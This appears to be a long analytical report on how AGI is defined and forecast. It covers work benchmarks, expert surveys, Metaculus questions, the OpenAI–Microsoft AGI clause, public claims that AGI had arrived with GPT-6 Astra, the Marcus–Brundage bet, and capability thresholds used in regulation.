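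These problems could explain part of a thirtyfold gap, but probably not all of it. METR's own finding that agents do worse on messy work also suggests that some of the gap is real. A real research task may depend on a conversation from last month or on knowing which of two files a colleague has abandoned. METR leaves this kind of context out so that its tests are fair to people and machines who have never seen the project. The internal figures are more relevant to a work-based definition, because employers need systems that can handle tasks that depend on such context.

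### A high ability score and a low work score

Only a few models have both an ability score and a work score. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on the ten mental abilities of a well-educated adult. In the first Remote Labor Index results, from Mazeika and colleagues, it matched the professional on four of 240 projects, or 1.7 per cent. Hendrycks led the work on the ability definition and is also a senior author of the Remote Labor Index.

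The two percentages measure different things, so the 33-fold difference between them doesn't show how much better GPT-5 is at thinking than at working. The ability score gives partial credit for each ability separately, while a client either accepts a project or doesn't. A designer with excellent taste who can't operate any design software would also score well on abilities and badly on projects. The Remote Labor Index also requires specialist skills that the ability definition leaves out on purpose. Most well-educated adults would fail most of its projects too, because they couldn't animate an advertisement or design a ring to a professional standard.

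The comparison shows that a model can have a high total score for mental abilities and still fail at almost all complete freelance projects. GPT-5's score of only 4 out of 10 for visual processing may be one reason, since many of the projects are visual. But researchers can't tell from one model which weakness matters most. They would need ability scores and project results for many models to see whether, for example, better visual processing leads to more accepted designs.

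### How far AI meets the four conditions

AI already meets the *high value* condition for some work. Clients paid for the original versions of the 38 projects on which Fable 5 matched the professional, and OpenAI's agents complete research tasks that highly paid staff would otherwise do.

It partly meets the condition of *complexity*. Fable 5's success rate doesn't fall on longer projects, so some of its successes must have been jobs that took a professional many hours. Recent models can also finish week-long software tasks. But agents do much worse when the instructions leave important decisions open. Epoch's criteria and METR's test-design task both show this weakness, as do the Center for AI Safety's examples of Fable 5 projects, none of which would satisfy a client.

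*Breadth across domains* is also partly met. GDPval shows that models can produce useful work in dozens of occupations, so they are not narrow the way a chess program is. But their reliability varies enormously. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes in one field and weeks in another. No test here covers work that depends on dealing with people, such as negotiating a contract or calming an angry customer, and the Remote Labor Index explicitly excludes it.

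The *minimal supervision* condition remains largely untested. The Remote Labor Index and METR allow no help after the brief, which is stricter than the definition requires. A freelance designer normally shows the client a draft, and an agent that failed without feedback might succeed after five minutes of it. None of these tests varies the amount of help to check this.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes having Fable 5.2 build a website that recreates a famously difficult literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dreary, and the second was like a game for small children. It also explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, but Fable 5.2 then fixed it within minutes. He thinks the finished website would have taken people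 months. A judge who saw only the first version would have failed it, even though Mollick's comments took very little of his time.

This is one enthusiastic user's experience, with no comparison group and no independent judge. The result also depended on someone who could tell that the first version was bad. A client who knew less about poetry might have accepted the confident explanations.

Mollick also tried something close to Suleyman's million-dollar test. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It evaluated 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about planned park and water projects before the official call for bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students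 had submitted the plan.

He suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be about 40 times the supervision he had specified, but less than a tenth of a full-time job. He stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would charge customers for something poor.

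## How the choice of threshold changes forecasts

Someone who accepts three hours of human help a week as "minimal supervision" will expect AGI sooner than someone who allows 20 minutes a month, even if both expect the same progress in AI. Changes in survey wording that look much smaller than this have moved the expected date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation qualifies "when unaided machines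 can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both questions, they told respondents to ignore work in which simply being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 (1,714 respondents) and of full automation by 2116 (774 respondents).

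This 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years, so chance in one sample doesn't explain the result.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Naming a late occupation may matter a lot, because the date for "all occupations" depends entirely on the last one. Someone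 reading "every task" may picture typical tasks instead of the hardest.

In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two further reasons. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may answer about adoption despite the instruction. The respondents' examples don't fit the first suggestion well. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of healthcare practitioners (56).

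Respondents could plausibly have misread the question as one about adoption, because experts on forecasting have done so too. In RAND's study, Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires "economic deployment", which the survey excluded. They also apply an older definition of HLMI to the 2047 date, under which machines need only match an ordinary person in most professions. That threshold is much lower than doing every task better and more cheaply, so their readers could think the surveyed researchers expected far weaker machines in 2047 than they did.

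The format of a question also affects forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by set years, and the other half gave years for set probabilities. Although both groups had the same definition, the first put HLMI 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Replacing "every task" with "all occupations" changed forecasts about four times as much.

All these dates reflect what researchers believed in 2023. A year earlier, the date for HLMI was 2060. The 2023 respondents also thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026, according to Live Science.

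### A newer survey with a more precise threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers to questions about AGI asked in April and May 2026. Under its definition, an AGI is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it does better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

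The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the chance that it would come by 2050 was even. A quarter of the probability fell before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts' figures imply an 80 per cent chance that it does and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

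The Institute's threshold looks easier to meet than HLMI. It excludes physical work, and a machine can fail a tenth of tasks and cost more than a person. Yet the Institute's experts, asked after two and a half more years of rapid progress, gave a later date than researchers had given for HLMI in 2023. The two groups were different, and the Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the system is built.

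According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in a survey about AI progress gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, which the survey defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This threshold is also limited to mental work, but the date is 20 years earlier than the one the Institute's experts gave. Surveys of this kind probably attract people who already expect fast progress, so the difference may come more from who answered than from the definition.

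### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast events and can later see how accurate they were. In January 2020, the user Anthony (2020) opened a question asking when somebody would build, test and announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to pass four tests, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed Ethan Mollick's tally of which models had passed them.

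| Test | First pass in Mollick's tally |
|---|---|
| A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for humanlike chatbots | GPT-4.5 |
| At least 90 per cent on a Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world | GPT-3 |
| A score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the pages | GPT-4 |
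| Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play | None |

Three of the four tests have been passed, but by three different models, so this isn't quite three-quarters of the way to an answer. The system must also have trained on fewer than ten past SAT exams, which would be hard to prove for a model trained on much of the internet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute conversations, and more determined judges might have caught it.

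In late October 2026 the question was still open, and the median estimate on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. The median had been 17 October 2027 a year earlier and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. The October forecasters put about a 25 per cent chance on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated old forecasts, and others may think that an existing system could already pass if somebody tested it.

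The companion question, about the first "general" AI system, sets a higher threshold. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, a prediction-market copy of the question, one system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.

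Current models do very well on written exams of this kind, so the car and the two-hour conversation are probably the main obstacles. In October 2026, the middle estimate was 8 November 2030. A year earlier it was June 2033, and Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 it was about 2070.

### Why checkable criteria give earlier dates

Metaculus requires a "general" AI to build a model car from physical parts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes no physical tasks. Metaculus forecasters still expect their version about 20 years sooner. Building one model car is much easier than outperforming a top professional in every office occupation, which the Institute's definition requires.

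Sarma and colleagues think this is a general tendency. A platform needs criteria that somebody can verify, so it has to replace a broad idea with a few specific tests, which are easier to meet. Suppose that general intelligence requires 100 abilities and a question tests four of them. A system with those four will pass even if it lacks the other 96. A system meets a list of criteria only when it meets the last of them, so removing 96 can bring the date forward but never push it back. Developers can also train for the four that remain.

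But a specific test can also delay an answer if it has little to do with the concept. The last unmet item in Mollick's tally was a video game from the 1980s. A company gains little by showing that its newest model can explore all 24 of the game's rooms under the question's rules, so a system could be doing a week of skilled office work while the "weakly general" question stays open. Specific tests therefore tend to give earlier dates only when they fairly sample what the concept requires and someone runs them.

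### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters may also be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people have put it into widely used products or workflows. In the third, it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

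A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. HLMI belongs to the first stage because the survey excluded adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, which is a step towards the second stage. "Transformative AI", AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, belongs to the third.

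The gaps between stages depend on how quickly companies adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that these gaps will be as long as they were for electricity, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They recommend using different stages for different policies. Safety rules should depend on capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used, while education and labour policy can wait for signs of economic change.

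### AI that matches the top experts

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, usually sets a higher bar for AGI than a work-based definition does. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean AI at the level of a competent employee would expect it sooner than the project does, even if they shared its view of the technology.

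The project's model first predicts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, the simplest version of the calculation uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The time remaining is

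5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives a date around May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, a figure the update derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be only about 15 months.

The full model then estimates how quickly automated coders and researchers would lead to TED-AI. Its forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible pace, with no government or company slowing development. The group had not been clear about this before August, and some members had been assuming it while the documentation implied the opposite. A forecaster who expects regulation would give a later date for the same system.

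In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

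METR's plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR published quickly and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors. A superhuman AI researcher is also not yet TED-AI, which has to match top lawyers, doctors and managers, so headlines that report this forecast as "AGI in 2027" change the threshold.

### How definitions changed policy advice

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president on a crisis about AGI. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying that its system had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

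Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first builder a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

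The exercises show that a vague term can affect decisions when people are short of time. They don't show how large the effect is, because RAND didn't assign definitions to participants at random. Somebody who already feared China might have been inclined to see AGI as a decisive weapon, and the fear would then explain both the definition and the advice. A better experiment would give similar groups the same scenario with different definitions.

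### When people agree on the definition

Definitions don't cause all of the disagreement, because people who adopt the same one still give different dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028 and Eli Lifland expected it in mid-2030, although they work together and use the same model. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts of when most purely cognitive labour will be automatable, and the middle dates are far apart. FutureSearch admits that it's "a bit of a stretch" to attribute this definition to some of the forecasters, so part of the spread may come from wording.

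Questions with a clear answer are better evidence of how much experts disagree about AI progress, because different definitions of "intelligence" can't explain the spread in their forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

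The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed on 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to AI that speeds up AI research. In that case, a year of accurate forecasts does little to show who is right about the longer term.

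In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked many predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to think the survey dates around 2050 are probably too late, though errors over 18 months don't show how large the errors will be over 25 years.

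Definitions therefore explain much of the disagreement between forecasts, and in the 2023 survey they affected forecasts more than the format of the question did. But professional AGI forecasters now mostly define AGI by cognitive work, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

### Writing a question that people can settle

A forecasting question is useful only if people who disagree about AI will accept the same answer when the question resolves. The problems with existing questions suggest several rules.

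- Ask about the event, and not about what people will say about it. A report on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) originally presented one result as the probability of "rapid" AI progress. As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, the survey had really asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, and that 90 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The expected share is then 26 per cent and the most likely share is 10 per cent, but neither is the probability.
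- Fix the tasks, the pass mark, the permitted human help and the standard of comparison. The Institute compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better at working with AI.
- State whether the system only has to exist, has to be on sale or has to be in wide use, and whether one system must pass every test.
- Choose independent judges by name or by a clear rule. One Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, required agreement from "industry experts", and a trader refused to bet on those terms because such experts are biased. The "general" AI question has a similar weakness, since a "confident credible statement" from the system's developer is enough to resolve it.
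- Arrange for somebody to run the test, and decide in advance what happens if nobody does. Otherwise a question can stay open for years after a capable system exists.
- Specify which date counts. A system might come out in March, pass the test in September and convince the judges in December.
- Ask separately for the chance that the event ever happens, and state any assumptions about wars, regulation or deliberate slowdowns.

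For example, a platform could ask whether a single AI system on sale in the United States before 1 January 2030 will reach 80 per cent coverage at a success rate of 0.9, on a test of 50,000 new jobs with all the rules fixed in advance. It would name the organisation that will run the test, and cancel the question if that organisation has published no result by the end of 2030. Somebody who thinks such a system wouldn't count as AGI could still give a probability, because the question doesn't use the term.

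## Who declares the threshold met

Forecasters can avoid the term AGI in their questions, but OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract that depended on it. A decision that AGI had been reached could have affected billions of dollars. By September 2026, when OpenAI's president and NVIDIA's chief executive spoke of AGI as having arrived, the contract no longer gave anyone a reason to check whether it had.

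### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. The licence would not cover anything that counted as AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording of this exclusion from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. At first, the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which did not specify what counted as "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's published account of its structure left the decision to its board. The board governed a nonprofit, which should have made it less eager for money, but the arrangement still let one party to the contract decide when the other's rights would end.

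A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profit, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than whether a system is "highly autonomous". But the agreement only required that the systems be able to generate the profits, so the two companies could still have argued over a forecast.

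Profit also depends on many things besides the system. If a price war wiped out the profits of two companies with equally capable AI, neither would have AGI by this measure. The figure is precise, but it doesn't measure intelligence or the ability to work. It makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them everything it owed.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision, and would include models built after AGI.

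The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by declaring AGI. But the companies didn't name the panel's members in their statement or include the definition the panel would apply. The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so if OpenAI had built a qualifying system and kept quiet for its own benefit, nobody else could have asked the panel for a verdict.

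OpenAI would usually have wanted the threshold declared met, and Microsoft would usually have opposed this. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so for each dollar of shared revenue it lost after a declaration, it would have regained at most 27 cents through its stake. Because their interests conflicted, both companies had a reason to examine the evidence closely, which a company judging its own product doesn't have.

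OpenAI and Microsoft never used their process for declaring AGI. In February 2026 they confirmed that the process and the definition of AGI were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman later told reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

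The renegotiation does not prove that the definition was unworkable. OpenAI had not publicly declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to test, and the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. But the companies presented the new terms as offering certainty and predictability, and a fixed date offers more of both than the definition did. The companies could argue for years about whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, but they are unlikely to argue about whether 2031 has arrived.

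### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Under the October 2025 terms, such a remark from OpenAI's president would have raised the question of whether he was formally declaring AGI. By September 2026, the remark had no effect on payments.

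Brockman was more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He suggested that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it, or the next one. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but he said it "hasn't played out like that at all". When the interviewer asked about memory and learning, Brockman said the real question was whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. That test is much closer to Chollet's idea of AGI than to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

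In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that "the AGI era" is a historical claim, not a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of the features of today's phones, and Astra might turn out to have begun something similar. That is a fair reading of Brockman, and it makes his claim nearly impossible to refute in 2026, because a historian in 2050 could decide he was right even if Astra failed every proposed test of AGI.

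On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of NVIDIA's processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang had made an earlier announcement in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, Fortune (2026) reports, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever. Fridman's question resembles Suleyman's million-dollar test, but the amount is a thousand times larger and there are fewer rules. Fridman set no limit on human help, and investors sometimes value a company at $1 billion before it has earned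 anything. Huang did not point to an AI that had built such a company.

Then, on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Within about six months, he had said that AGI was here, that the milestone made no sense, and again that AGI had arrived. All three statements help NVIDIA if they persuade customers that its chips already do valuable work. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but without a stated test, readers have nothing else to judge his claims by.

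### The replies

AGI Society tried to supply the missing test by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's game to Nilsson's employment test. It concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test (which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain), the comparison relied on evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra.

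OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem raised the same difficulty. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that software could check. A company with several systems can therefore give the impression that one system has the abilities of all of them.

The scores that OpenAI reported for Astra ranged from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, so whether the model appears to meet the threshold depends largely on who chooses the test. OpenAI also left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports. There may be an innocent reason, but such a benchmark is the obvious evidence for meeting a definition based on economically valuable work.

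Gary Marcus complained that Huang had provided "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Marcus also raised Huang's financial incentive. People who don't sell chips also disagreed among themselves. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

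The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang's verdict but used a different method. It had published its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and divides it into four stages. Forrester found that Astra had reached the first stage. Astra wrote new tools during a game, but when the session ended it forgot what it had learned, and its collaboration was limited.

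Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, but they are too loose. A first-stage AGI needs to be effective only "within a specific domain" and "under close supervision", which drops two of the four conditions, breadth and minimal supervision. Almost any good coding agent could qualify. Forrester also judged the accuracy of its own forecast, and it ends the article by offering clients a guidance session on what to do about AGI.

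### Ten tasks and a bet

Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to ten much harder tasks. But Marcus and Brundage published those tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared. Still, having two standards lets a critic point to whichever one AI hasn't met.

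Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. He and Marcus bet on whether AI could do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They described four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people. In that order, an AI would have to:

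- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
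- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

A system that failed at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries could do at most seven tasks, so passing with eight requires at least one achievement that hardly any human manages. Forrester is right that this looks more like superintelligence than AGI. But Marcus and Brundage claimed only that eight would be strong evidence of AGI, so a system could fall short of eight and still be AGI.

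The list also leaves supervision open for most tasks, requiring "little or no human involvement" only for the books, screenplays and discoveries. The bet permits modest preparation for every task. Marcus and Brundage put this at roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring.

They handled changes to the rules better than most. When the mathematician Daniel Litt questioned the proof task, they published a clarification saying that the AI would have to translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, restricted to proofs that build on existing libraries of checked mathematics. If each result is independent of the others, a system that succeeds on 95 per cent of papers would get all 20 right only about 36 per cent of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed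 on nearly 97 per cent.

Judges whom both sides accept will decide the result, and may take months to do so. They can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, so that a lack of commercial interest doesn't decide the bet, but they may then have to guess whether the task is feasible.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He stands to win the bet, and he wrote this before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. At least two tasks now look close. Astra can translate a difficult proof into checkable form, but the task requires doing this for 20 papers from different fields. It also learned nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3 in the setup with memory, though those are simpler than most commercial video games. The judges might also have to decide whether a famous mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-level scientific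 discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does, so the terms make sense as a bet for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning. But in January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance, though there has been nearly two years of progress since then.

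### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

While Brockman was calling AGI a spiritual concept, OpenAI declared that a model had met a much narrower threshold. Astra was the first model it judged to have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, which sets thresholds for particular dangers. Axios says such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI realised Astra might reach this level, it slowed the release to add safety tests. It then limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of trusted testers.

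Nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI before taking these steps. The same precautions would apply to a model that was critical for cybersecurity but useless at bookkeeping. The threshold also came with consequences, unlike Brockman's and Huang's announcements.

OpenAI still wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and can revise both, and phrases such as "well-protected" leave it some room for interpretation. But an announcement of AGI attracts customers, while a "critical" rating delays a product and restricts its sale, so OpenAI is more believable when it rates a model "critical" than when it announces AGI. Outsiders have more reason to worry when a company finds that a profitable model falls just short of the threshold. Even a "critical" rating is imperfect evidence, because a reputation for dangerous power can also be good publicity.

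Governments can use narrow thresholds for planning too. Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers for reconsidering any assumption that advanced AI is far off. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be near, because METR's latest trend would take AI from one-week to three-week tasks in about six months. The second needs more work, because someone has to decide what counts as half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies are best placed to track this but may not want to share what they find. They want governments and charities to fund evaluation outside the companies, with test material kept secret.

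### What the law measures

Two prominent AI laws apply without anyone having to decide whether a model is AGI. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition could include chatbots that nobody calls AGI. The Act imposes stricter duties on models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

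A developer can count the calculations used to train a model before training is finished, and a regulator can check the count against the developer's records. Microsoft and OpenAI also chose a limit on computing power in October 2025, which would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Such limits are weak because they measure what went into a system rather than what the system can do. As training methods improve, a model below the limit can do what once required a model far above it, so lawmakers have to keep revising the number.

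Official reviews of Astra didn't settle the matter either. Brockman told reporters that the American government had asked for no changes to the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). But that review is voluntary and explicitly not an approval, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

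### Choosing judges and changing the rules

Fixing a threshold in advance makes a verdict harder to manipulate, but it doesn't make the threshold a good one. The $100 billion figure and Forrester's first stage were both in writing before anyone claimed to have reached them, yet the figure measured profit and the stage could be met by a closely supervised specialist. People who dispute a definition need to argue about what it measures before they argue about whether anything has met it.

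Unlike the September announcements, the bet and the October 2025 contract each involved an opponent with a reason to deny that AGI had been reached. A public test of AGI could do the same by having critics and developers choose the judges together, as Marcus and Brundage agreed to do. It should also let outsiders request a verdict. Under the contract, only OpenAI could send a case to the panel, and a developer might not ask for a verdict if a finding of AGI would bring regulation.

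Some revision is unavoidable even when testers are careful. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch. The important questions are who agrees to a change and which results it affects. OpenAI and Microsoft could abandon their definition in a private negotiation because it bound only the two of them. If a law or an international agreement used a threshold for AGI, many other people would depend on it, so the developers whose systems it covered shouldn't be able to change it on their own.
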